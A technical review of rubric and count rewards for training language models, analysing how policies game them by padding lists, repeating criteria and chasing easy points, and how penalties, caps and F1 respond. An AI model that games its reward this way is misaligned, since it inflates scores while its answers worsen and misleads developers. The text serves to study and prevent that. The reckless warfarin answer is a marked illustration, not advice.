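# Rewards that pay for the number of criteria met: how they are gamed, and how penalties and caps respond

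## How a list of criteria becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria, which are checkable statements about a language model's answer, such as "states the correct dose". Each criterion usually has points attached. Another language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns these verdicts into one score. Developers first used such scores to compare finished models. They now also use them as rewards, so training shifts the model (called the policy) towards whatever kind of answer scores higher.

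Most of these formulas add points for each criterion met, so an answer that meets one more earns more. Similarly, a model that lists labels or states facts may earn more for each correct one. A reward that rises with the number of criteria met or items credited is a count reward. It works well as long as the extra entries improve the answer. But a model can also collect points with entries that are easy, repetitive or true of almost anything, so the score rises while the answer stays the same or gets worse. Researchers have measured this in several settings and have tried to prevent it with penalties, limits and stricter scoring rules.

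### Why developers turned to rubrics

For some tasks, a program can compare a mathematical result with the known value or run code against tests, which makes the reward hard to dispute. Medical advice and essays can't be checked this way. One substitute is a reward model, a network trained on many human choices between pairs of answers. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists its drawbacks: it needs a lot of preference data, gives developers little control over which qualities count, and can learn to reward surface features such as length and formatting. Another substitute is to ask a judge for a single overall grade from 1 to 10. A rubric breaks that grade into smaller questions that a judge can answer more reliably.

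The now common form of the idea comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which made the rubric the training reward. Rubrics were already used as tests, as in OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from a reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the resulting scores. Rewarding a model for matching an answer key is a special case of this method, in which the rubric has one criterion.

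Their best variant beat training on a single overall grade by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The smaller figure is probably more trustworthy, since HealthBench is itself a rubric test and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A side experiment on HealthBench prompts separated the effects of the rubric and the reference answer. Training on an overall grade alone scored 23.9%, and showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics written without the reference answer scored 32.0%, and rubrics written with it scored 35.9%. So the rubric helped in both conditions, though the reference answer accounts for much of the total gain.

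Longer lists also did better than short ones in another comparison, where full rubrics led to a score of 37.2% and rubrics with only the essential criteria led to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, but the result is a fair reason not to treat every additional criterion as padding.

### From verdicts to a score

In an invented case, a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A physician writes five criteria, one of which describes a fault and carries negative points. The judge then marks each of four answers against the list.

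| Criterion | Points | Thorough answer | Short answer | Mixed answer | Reckless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | +8 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Names paracetamol as the usual alternative | +5 | yes | no | no | no |
| Tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking a new painkiller | +4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
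| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +3 | no | no | yes | no |
| Tells the patient that a few ibuprofen tablets will do no harm | −6 | no | no | yes | yes |
| **Points earned** | | 17 | 12 | 9 | −6 |
| **Score** | | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.30 |

The score is a normalised weighted sum. Write $w_j$ for the points of criterion $j$, and let $z_j(y)$ be 1 if the judge finds that criterion true of answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. Then

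$$s(y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, z_j(y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

The numerator is the points the answer earned minus the points it lost. The denominator is the total of the positive points available (here 8 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 20), so a perfect answer scores 1 and a bad enough one scores below 0. HealthBench uses this formula, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. Accounts of its last step differ. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to 0, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes averaging over all conversations first and clipping only the mean. The difference may be minor for a leaderboard, but it matters more if the score serves as a reward, for reasons explained below.

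Other systems use similar formulas. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives every criterion equal weight, so the reward is the fraction of criteria met. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the general reward as a weighted sum with no denominator. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, describe adding up the points of satisfied criteria as a common approach, then propose a different one. In all these formulas, each criterion counts separately toward the reward, which is what additive aggregation means. (A judge can also take in the whole rubric and return one grade, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation.) *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, treats faults more harshly. A confirmed fault cancels the credit for everything else, so the mixed answer about ibuprofen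 would get 0 instead of 0.45.

Gunjal and colleagues use "pitfall" criteria, which reward an answer for avoiding a mistake instead of penalizing it for making one. A pitfall criterion has a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. The weights of the criteria met are added up and divided by the sum of all the weights. In the ibuprofen case, the last criterion would become "does not tell the patient that ibuprofen is harmless" and be worth +6, which would raise the total to 26. The thorough answer would then score 23/26, or 0.88, and the reckless one would score 0. A blank page would score 6/26, or 0.23, because it avoids the mistake.

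The sign of a criterion's weight is easy to get wrong. Two of Gunjal and colleagues' sample rubrics each contain a pitfall with weight −1. The acidosis pitfall describes a fault, failing to mention the danger of correcting the condition too fast, while the chemistry pitfall describes good behaviour, not making a certain false assumption. Adding up the printed weights of the criteria an answer meets would therefore deduct a point for getting the chemistry right. Changing both weights to +0.9, as in the training runs, fixes the chemistry item but would reward an answer for leaving out the acidosis warning, unless the wording changed too.

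### From a score to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an answer, a procedure assigns the answer a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. The policy learns only from the rewards, without seeing a correct answer to copy.

Most of the experiments with rubric rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (sixteen in the work of Gunjal and colleagues), and each answer's reward counts only in comparison with the rest of its group. In the notation of DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ answers has the advantage

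$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Another term in the objective keeps the policy from drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model from before this stage of training.

The four answers about ibuprofen have a mean score of 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so their advantages are 1.05 for the thorough answer, 0.47 for the short one, 0.12 for the mixed one and −1.63 for the reckless one. The reckless answer lowers the mean enough that training slightly reinforces the mixed answer, even though it tells a patient on warfarin that a few ibuprofen tablets will do no harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that GRPO assigns the same value to every token (word or piece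 of a word) in an answer, so the dangerous sentence is reinforced as much as the useful warning next to it. Clipping the reckless answer's score from −0.30 to 0 raises the mean to 0.475, which leaves the mixed answer just below the mean and makes its advantage slightly negative.

Dividing all the rewards in a group by the same constant does not change the advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Adding a constant to all of them has no effect either. The ibuprofen pitfall can therefore be written as a deduction of 6 or as a credit of 6 for avoiding it, and the GRPO update will be the same even though the scores differ.

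Dividing by the standard deviation has the drawback of magnifying small differences in reward. Suppose the policy improves until every answer to the ibuprofen question meets the three most heavily weighted criteria and avoids the fault, and half of the answers also list the signs of bleeding. The scores are then 0.85 and 1.00, and the advantages are −1 and +1. A three-point criterion now moves the policy about as strongly as the whole difference between the thorough answer and the other answers did before. Lambert describes how groups with little variation in reward get outsized advantages, and describes a variant of GRPO that omits the division. However, that variant gives less weight to hard prompts where only one or two answers in the group succeed.

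All of this training maximizes a number that stands in for what the developers want. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In machine learning, the corresponding failure is called reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up while the quality the developers intended goes down.

Wolfe argues that detailed rubrics reduce the risk of reward hacking because they make the judge more reliable. That seems right when the policy exploits the judge's errors, such as a bias toward long answers. It does not help when the policy earns easy points by actually meeting the easy criteria. The total can then reward the wrong answer even if the judge is correct about every criterion, and Shan and Shao accordingly describe reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle rubric.

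### Precision, recall and F1

Problems with counting are easiest to see in a plain list. Suppose the same patient takes ten drugs besides warfarin, four of which interact dangerously with it, and a model has to name those four. It names three drugs, of which two are correct and one is a false alarm.

Precision is the share of the named items that are correct, here 2/3. Recall is the share of the wanted items that the model found, here 2/4. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

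$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{4}{7}\approx 0.57.$$

If the model instead copies out all ten drugs, recall rises to 1 because the list includes every dangerous one, while precision drops to 4/10. A reward of one point per correct drug doubles from 2 to 4, but F1, the standard compromise between precision and recall, is again 4/7. So a reward based on correct items alone gives the higher score to the model that made no selection, and F1 gives both models the same score. A pharmacist might well prefer one list to the other, depending on whether a missed interaction or a false alarm is worse, but F1 doesn't reflect that preference because it weights precision and recall equally.

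Leaving aside deductions, the rubric score from the ibuprofen case is a kind of recall. It is the weighted share of wanted things that the answer supplied, also called rubric coverage. The denominator doesn't grow with the length of the answer, so an answer can add five irrelevant paragraphs, or a false claim that the physician never thought of, and keep its 0.85. Only the negative criteria penalize unwanted content, as a measure of precision would, and they catch only the faults that the rubric's author foresaw. Good negative criteria are hard to write, at least for a model. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their machine-written rubrics, the trained policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench, the same as with them. They suggest that writing good pitfall criteria requires anticipating a model's mistakes, which often takes human expertise.

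### Where a count can pay

A count can enter a reward at three different places, and "precision" means something slightly different at each.

The writer of an answer earns points for the criteria it meets. Somebody else has fixed the rubric, so the writer cannot earn more than the points for meeting every criterion, but it can stretch the answer to touch as many criteria as possible. The score is accurate if answers that meet more criteria are better, which depends more on the rubric than on the writer.

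A model that produces a list earns points for the items a checker credits, which may be diagnoses, labels, key phrases or separate facts in a long text. Precision has its usual meaning here, the share of listed items that are correct. If the reward counts credited items without dividing by the number wanted, it has no built-in upper limit, and a model that knows many true but trivial facts can keep listing them to earn more.

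**The rubric generator**, a model that writes the criteria, may itself be trained with a reward. If that reward includes a point for each criterion that a checker accepts as valid, training encourages the generator to write more criteria. The generators that Gunjal and colleagues used had no such reward. They were asked for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and wrote 7.5 on average.

The criteria in a precise generated rubric are valid, meaning that they are correct and bear on the quality of an answer to this particular prompt. They also separate better answers from worse ones, which a valid criterion may fail to do. "Is written in clear language" is a reasonable thing to ask of advice about ibuprofen, but all four answers in the table could satisfy it, including the reckless one. In a rubric that Lambert reprints for a prompt about a museum exhibit, some of the ten criteria are specific, such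 as the demand for exactly five artifacts, while others, such as consistent style and format, would fit almost any request.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) applies this test of separation during training. Its generator looks at the policy's current answers, proposes refined criteria, judges the answers against every criterion, and discards the criteria that don't distinguish between them. If the generator were rewarded only for the number of valid criteria, it would have an incentive to keep them.

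## Theory: what a count pays for and how extra criteria weaken a score

Many rounds of training towards higher scores shape a policy much as if it calculated whether each extra item was worth adding, though it makes no such calculation. We can therefore predict what a reward encourages by comparing the expected reward with and without an extra item. The comparison depends on $p$, the probability that the checker credits the item.

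### When another item pays

Suppose a physician's reference list for a difficult case contains four diagnoses. A model has six candidates, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 of matching an entry on that list, and it names them in that order. The expected number of matches is the sum of the probabilities, whether or not the matches are independent.

A pure count gives one point per match. An extra item raises the expected reward by $p$, so the model does best by naming all six as long as every $p$ is above zero. If the reward also deducts $L$ for every item named, right or wrong, an extra item adds $p-L$ and is worth naming only when $p>L$. With a penalty of 0.5, the model should stop after three. If the reward instead deducts $c$ only for each wrong item, an extra item adds $p-c(1-p)$, which is positive when $p>c/(1+c)$. Deducting one point per wrong item therefore also sets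 the threshold at 0.5.

Unlike the expected number correct, the expected fraction correct is highest for a list containing only the surest item. The expected fraction is the average of the items' probabilities of being correct, so adding an item raises it only if that item's probability is above the current average. No item is more likely to be correct than the surest one, so adding to the list can't raise the average.

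F1 falls in between. Let $k$ be the number of items named so far, $R$ the number on the reference list and $T$ the expected number of matches. Expected F1 is then $F=2T/(k+R)$, and one more item raises it when

$$\frac{2(T+p)}{k+1+R}>\frac{2T}{k+R}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{T}{k+R}=\frac{F}{2}.$$

An item is worth adding only if its probability is more than half the current F1. After three diagnoses, F1 is 0.69, so the threshold is 0.34 and the fourth candidate (0.4) exceeds it. After four, the threshold is 0.35, and the fifth candidate (0.2) falls below it.

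| Items named | Probability of the newest | Expected count | Count minus 0.5 per item | Expected fraction correct | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | **0.90** | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.4 | **0.9** | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.1 | **3.1** | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

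So the same beliefs about the same patient lead to a list of one, three, four or six diagnoses, depending only on the scoring rule.

A cap can limit either the number of items graded or the number of points awarded. If the checker grades only the first $K$ items, the model should name its $K$ most likely candidates and stop. If the checker grades every item but awards at most $K$ points, extra items still help because they can make up for others that don't match. With a limit of two points and independent matches, naming two diagnoses scores 1.7 points on average, naming three scores 1.90 and naming four scores 1.94. The incentive to pad shrinks quickly but remains until the maximum score is certain.

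*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that when a system's probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off for F1 is half of the best F1 the system can achieve. Since F1 never exceeds 1, the cut-off never exceeds 0.5, and it drops as the system gets worse. A penalty of 0.5 per item, by contrast, sets the same cut-off for every model. Under F1, an item with probability 0.1 belongs on the list if every other candidate is less likely, but not if the model has many other candidates at 0.5.

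A system with no information does best under F1 by naming everything. In the earlier warfarin example, four of the ten drugs are dangerous, so a model that can't tell them apart should give each a 0.4 probability of being dangerous. Naming one drug then has an expected F1 of 0.16, naming four gets 0.40, and naming all ten gets 0.57. Lipton and colleagues consider this behavior undesirable for rare labels, and it seems just as undesirable in a reward. Padding does lower the F1 of a model that could have chosen well, but a model early in training may not be able to choose well.

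All of these rules depend on the probability that the checker gives credit, which is not the probability that the item is useful. If the checker accepts "an infection" as a match for "Lyme disease", the vague entry is the surer one. Every rule in the table then ranks it higher, and the fraction correct may lead the model to name nothing else. (Conjunctive aggregation changes the calculation, because an item then pays only in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group holds too.)

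### Duplicates act as extra weight

Two criteria that always receive the same verdict have the same effect as one criterion worth their combined points. A rubric can therefore give a requirement three times its intended weight by repeating it across three criteria, even though each criterion's points look normal.

In the ibuprofen rubric from the previous section, the thorough answer earned 17 points and the mixed answer, which contains a dangerous falsehood, earned 9. Only the mixed answer listed the signs of bleeding, for 3 points. If the rubric's author had written that criterion in four slightly different wordings, each worth 3 points, the mixed answer would earn 18 of 29 points (0.62) and the thorough one still 17 (0.59). The mixed answer would then score highest of the four, even though no verdict had changed and the judge had made no mistake.

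*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case with equal weights. Because its one recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria, an answer about longer working hours outscores a better answer that explains both benefits and drawbacks. In another of the paper's cases, the criteria don't overlap but many of them are minor, and an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one by adding a heading and a friendly closing. More generally, a policy can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), this is how weighted sums allow reward hacking.

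They propose asking a language model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair, and computing weights from the answers. This should help with the heading and the friendly closing, but it is less clear that it deals with duplicates. When two criteria overlap, the model may rate neither as more important, and the method then treats them as equals. It doesn't divide one weight between the copies, so three wordings of an important requirement could each get the full weight of that requirement.

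Duplicate criteria also remain a problem when a random part of the rubric is left out at each training step. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows that if each criterion is dropped with probability $f$, a requirement written $r$ times disappears completely with probability only $f^r$. At $f=0.5$, a requirement written once is absent half the time, and one written three times is absent an eighth of the time. The paper proposes grouping criteria with similar text and dropping each group as a block.

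Some repetition among criteria may be worth keeping. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes criteria from several roles' standpoints. The method deletes exact copies but keeps near-copies, on the grounds that a criterion produced independently under several roles is probably important. That is reasonable if the roles are independent, but when one model plays all of them, agreement may reflect only that model's tendencies.

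The same problem arises when the model writes the list and the checker credits each paraphrase separately. A count penalty does nothing to prevent this. With a penalty of 0.5 per item, each rewording of the surest diagnosis still adds 0.4 points on average, so six rewordings score 2.4 points, compared with 0.9 for the best honest list in the table. The penalty discourages unlikely items but not repeats of a likely one, so it has to be combined with a check for redundancy.

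### The number met and the share met

For a fixed rubric, dividing the score by the number of criteria does not remove the incentive to meet more of them. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets 14 beats one that meets 13, whether the scores are 14 and 13 or 0.70 and 0.65.

The two versions also produce the same advantages in GRPO, since these don't depend on the scale of the rewards. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and the advantages are exactly the same only if that constant is zero (*Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, 2026). In practice the difference should be small unless the rewards in a group are almost identical.

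The equivalence depends on dividing by the standard deviation. In the variant without that step, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), the size of the rewards affects the size of the update. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer in a group of eight succeeds, leaving out the division makes the advantages almost three times smaller. Without the division, counts would give every criterion the same influence, while shares would give each criterion on a rubric of 5 four times the influence of one on a rubric of 20, because meeting it changes the share by 0.20 instead of 0.05. Counts and shares would still rank the answers to any one prompt in the same order.

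Standardisation also applies only to the total reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that multiplying one component of a summed reward by a constant can reverse which of two outputs GRPO prefers, and proposes standardising each component before adding them. This would remove differences in scale between components, but a duplicated criterion would still count twice because both copies enter the sum.

When the system controls the list, rewarding the count and rewarding the share favor different lists. In the diagnosis example, the expected count is highest with six items, but the expected share is highest with one, because each added item also increases the denominator. Likewise, a rubric generator rewarded for each valid criterion does best with a long rubric, while one rewarded for the share of criteria that are valid does best with a very short rubric of safe ones.

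### Dilution

Extra criteria can make the gap between two scores smaller. This does no harm in itself, because GRPO removes the scale, but it does harm if the gap shrinks relative to the judge's errors.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and the rubric has $m$ criteria of equal weight. A meets $d$ criteria that B misses, and on the remaining $m-d$ the two answers are alike. The judge gets each verdict wrong with probability $e$, independently of all the others. A criterion that an answer meets then adds $1-e$ to its expected count, and one that it misses adds $e$. Each of the $d$ separating criteria contributes $1-2e$ to the expected gap, and the others contribute nothing. Noise, however, comes from everywhere. There are $2m$ verdicts, each with variance $e(1-e)$, so

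$$\frac{\text{expected gap}}{\text{noise}}=\frac{(1-2e)\,d}{\sqrt{2e(1-e)\,m}}.$$

The numerator depends on the criteria that separate the answers, and the denominator depends on all of them. With $d=2$ and an error rate of 10%, the ratio is 1.69 for a rubric of five criteria and 0.84 for a rubric of twenty. The worse answer scores strictly higher about 2% of the time with five criteria and 13% of the time with twenty, while ties rise from about 10% to 14%. The fifteen additional criteria may all be valid, but they give the judge thirty more chances to make a mistake across the two answers.

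With a perfect judge, $e$ is zero and extra criteria on which the answers agree cannot change the order. Real judges make errors. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures "reward gain", the difference between a judge's average score for answers that truly meet a criterion and for answers that don't. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, giving yes-or-no verdicts, the mean gain was 0.71. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, the gain equals $1-2e$, so $e$ is about 15%, which lowers the two ratios in the example to 1.26 and 0.63.

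Fan and colleagues also found that the gain varied a lot between criteria, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 (some of which is probably sampling noise, since they estimate each gain from one group of candidate answers). A criterion's real influence is its assigned weight times its gain, so the judge's decisiveness acts as another hidden weight. They split the reward difference between two answers into three parts:

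$$R_i-R_j=\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{m}}_{\text{difference in criteria met}}+\underbrace{G_{ij}}_{\text{unequal gains}}+\underbrace{E_{ij}}_{\text{remaining error}}$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of criteria answer $i$ truly meets and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. Using the judge's continuous scores, the reward ranked 99.0% of pairs in the order of their true counts when the unequal gains favoured the answer that met more criteria, and 86.4% when they favoured the other answer. The experiment tests whether a judge can count criteria reliably, not whether the answer with the higher count is better.

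GRPO can make dilution worse because it magnifies small differences in reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* gives the example of a group of eight answers in which seven receive equal rewards and one receives a slightly higher reward. The higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35 each. If eight equally good answers are scored on twenty criteria and the judge makes a single error in favour of one answer, training will reinforce that answer as strongly as if it had been the only correct one.

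Extra criteria can of course help. In the opposite case A is better on every criterion, so $d=m$ and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{(1-2e)\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{2e(1-e)}},$$

which grows with the square root of $m$. At a 10% error rate it doubles from 4.2 with five criteria to 8.4 with twenty. Most rubrics lie between the two cases. If a new criterion favours the better answer in a share $\delta$ of comparisons and is neutral in the rest, the ratio improves roughly when $\delta$ is greater than $d/2m$, half the share of existing criteria that separate the answers. For a rubric of five with two that separate, the sixth criterion has to do so in about one comparison in five.

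That share also changes during training. As the policy learns to meet the easier criteria in every answer, $d$ falls and $m$ stays the same, so a rubric that worked well at the start gets noisier even if nobody edits it. Yazdani and colleagues reach a related conclusion with item response theory, the statistics of exam questions. They give each criterion a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with the quality of the answer. A criterion that nearly every answer passes carries almost no information about quality. They prove that once two criteria differ in these respects, no fixed set of points gives the best possible signal-to-noise ratio at every level of quality. The proof assumes that all the verdicts depend on a single underlying quality and are independent given that quality.

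### Correlated errors

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A judge that is impressed by an answer's tone may mark it up on every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's errors on any two criteria for the same answer, counting an error as positive when it favours the answer. The noise is then larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, with these effects at an error rate of 10%:

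| Criteria | Two separate the answers, $\rho=0$ | Two separate, $\rho=0.25$ | All separate, $\rho=0$ | All separate, $\rho=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.19 | 4.22 | 2.98 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 8.43 | 3.52 |
| 80 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 16.87 | 3.70 |

Correlation speeds up dilution and removes most of the benefit of good criteria. In the last column, the ratio can never exceed 3.77, however many criteria the rubric has. Survey statisticians use the same formula to calculate effective sample size, where $k$ correlated measurements are equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones, and never more than $1/\rho$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to a panel of nine language models that classified how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The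 formula also applies to rubrics, but these figures do not, because Kohli measured correlation between judges rather than between criteria.

A rough comparison suggests that something similar happens with criteria. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), accuracy rose from 69.8% with one criterion to 74.4% with twenty. Twenty independent and equally informative criteria would have raised it to about 99%.

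Scoring each criterion in a separate call to the judge should reduce the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade 2,377 student essays and found that separate calls for each dimension halved the effect. This is a single-author preprint, and the result comes from a test added after the main study. A matched comparison in the same paper found no credible evidence that the models had a stronger halo effect than trained human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges one criterion at a time by default to reduce the halo effect.

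Errors that affect both answers equally matter much less. Sunkavalli's judges differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, which would be a serious problem if scores were compared with a fixed pass mark. In GRPO, however, the same judge normally grades the whole group, so a 100-point deduction from every answer cancels out. If the judge misreads a criterion in the same way for A and for B, the gap between them also stays the same.

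Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, put the separate cases into one expression. Let $w$ be the criteria's weights, $\mu$ their edges (how strongly each verdict leans towards the better answer on average) and $\Sigma$ the covariance of their errors. If all edges are positive and no two criteria are perfectly correlated, the chance of preferring the wrong answer is at most

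$$\exp\left(-\frac12\,\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}\right).$$

A new criterion adds its edge to the numerator, and its variance and correlations with the other criteria to the denominator. Shen and colleagues use this to justify deleting redundant criteria and giving less weight to groups of criteria whose verdicts move together. One advantage is that $\Sigma$ can be estimated from unlabelled answers, while estimating $\mu$ requires knowing which answers are better. But verdicts on unlabelled answers also move together when good answers tend to meet many criteria at once, so the method may discount some real agreement about quality along with the shared errors.

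### Pay for one task and neglect of another

A reward may damage qualities that no criterion mentions, even if the rubric has no duplicates and the judge is nearly perfect. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a standard economic model of this, in which an employer wants a worker to do several things and can measure only some of them. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

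In the two-task version, the teacher chooses an effort $t_1$ on basic skills and $t_2$ on higher-order thinking, at a personal cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. The school values the result at $B(t_1,t_2)$ but observes only $t_1$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. It pays a fixed wage plus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. The teacher increases $t_1$ until a further unit costs as much as it pays, and increases $t_2$ only as long as doing so is no burden. The best rate of pay is

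$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each task, and $r$ is the teacher's aversion to risk. The important term is $C_{12}$, which describes how effort on one task changes the cost of effort on the other. When it is positive the tasks compete, and each extra unit of $t_1$ reduces $t_2$ by $C_{12}/C_{22}$.

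For example, suppose the measurement is perfect ($\sigma^2=0$) and $C_{22}=1$, so that $\alpha=B_1-C_{12}B_2$. If both tasks are worth 1 and $C_{12}=0.5$, the school should pay 0.5 for each unit of basic skills, half its value. If higher-order thinking is worth 2 instead, the school should pay nothing for test scores, even though it can measure them without error. If the tasks help each other, with $C_{12}=-0.5$ and both worth 1, it should pay 1.5, more than the basic skills alone are worth.

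Holmstrom and Milgrom get a more drastic result by assuming that the burden of work depends only on total effort, not on how the worker divides it among tasks. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on it more profitable than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor puts all their effort into punctuality. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

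These results rest on several assumptions. Pay is linear in measured performance and the noise is normal. The worker has constant risk aversion, the employer has none, costs rise ever faster with effort, and the benefits to the employer have diminishing returns. The worker also has to be willing to do some work without a bonus, since otherwise a fixed wage would produce nothing at all. (Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that linear pay is less arbitrary than it looks, because it is optimal in a related model where the worker adjusts effort continuously.)

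A language model earns no wage and has no aversion to risk, so only part of this carries over. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) keeps the division of effort and replaces the worker's costs with a fixed budget. An answer has $N$ dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers fewer than $N$. The policy acts as if it put a weight of $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$ on each dimension that the evaluation covers and $(1-\lambda)w_i$ on each one that it doesn't. Here $w_i$ is the dimension's true value, $r_i$ is the value the reward assigns to it, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the reward drives behaviour.

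Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable ($w_i=1$), the rubric covers only one and rewards it at its true value, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The ideal is to split effort equally. With $\lambda=0.5$, the covered dimension gets 80% of the effort. With $\lambda=0.9$, it gets 99%, and total value is about 23% below the ideal. Listing the covered requirement three times in the rubric, so that $r_1=3$, raises the covered dimension's share at $\lambda=0.5$ from 80% to 94%.

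Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their assumptions justify for real training. They assume that total effort is fixed and that effort on one dimension never improves another, so extra effort on a covered dimension must be taken from elsewhere. This is plausible for an answer with a strict word limit, where a sentence about one topic displaces a sentence about another, but less plausible for what a model learns over a whole training run. For example, practice at checking for drug interactions could also improve the answer on points that no criterion mentions. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's notation, this is a negative $C_{12}$, which is a reason to reward the measured task more.

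## Experiments on models that produce lists of labels or phrases

Counting is simplest when a model outputs a list and people have written a reference list for the same input. Researchers can then see how many items the model named, how many matched, and how both numbers change with the reward. Two such tasks are naming the key phrases of a scientific paper and naming the emotions of a person in a video. In the key phrase task, researchers started with models that wrote too few phrases, the opposite of padding.

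### Keyphrases and a reward that switches

Keyphrases are short phrases that summarise a document, such as "support vector machine" for a paper that uses that method. A keyphrase is called present if it occurs word for word in the title or abstract, and absent if it doesn't. Absent keyphrases are much harder to produce. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Keyphrase Generation via Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Rewards*, started from four models trained to imitate reference lists. One of them wrote 4.3 phrases per paper on average, while the reference lists had 5.3. It wrote too few absent phrases (0.6 instead of 2.4) and too many present ones (3.7 instead of 2.8).

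Their reward changes with the length of the list. With $k$ phrases named, $R$ on the reference list and $T$ matches, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}T/R & \text{if } k<R\quad\text{(recall)}\\[4pt] 2T/(k+R) & \text{if } k\ge R\quad(F_1).\end{cases}$$

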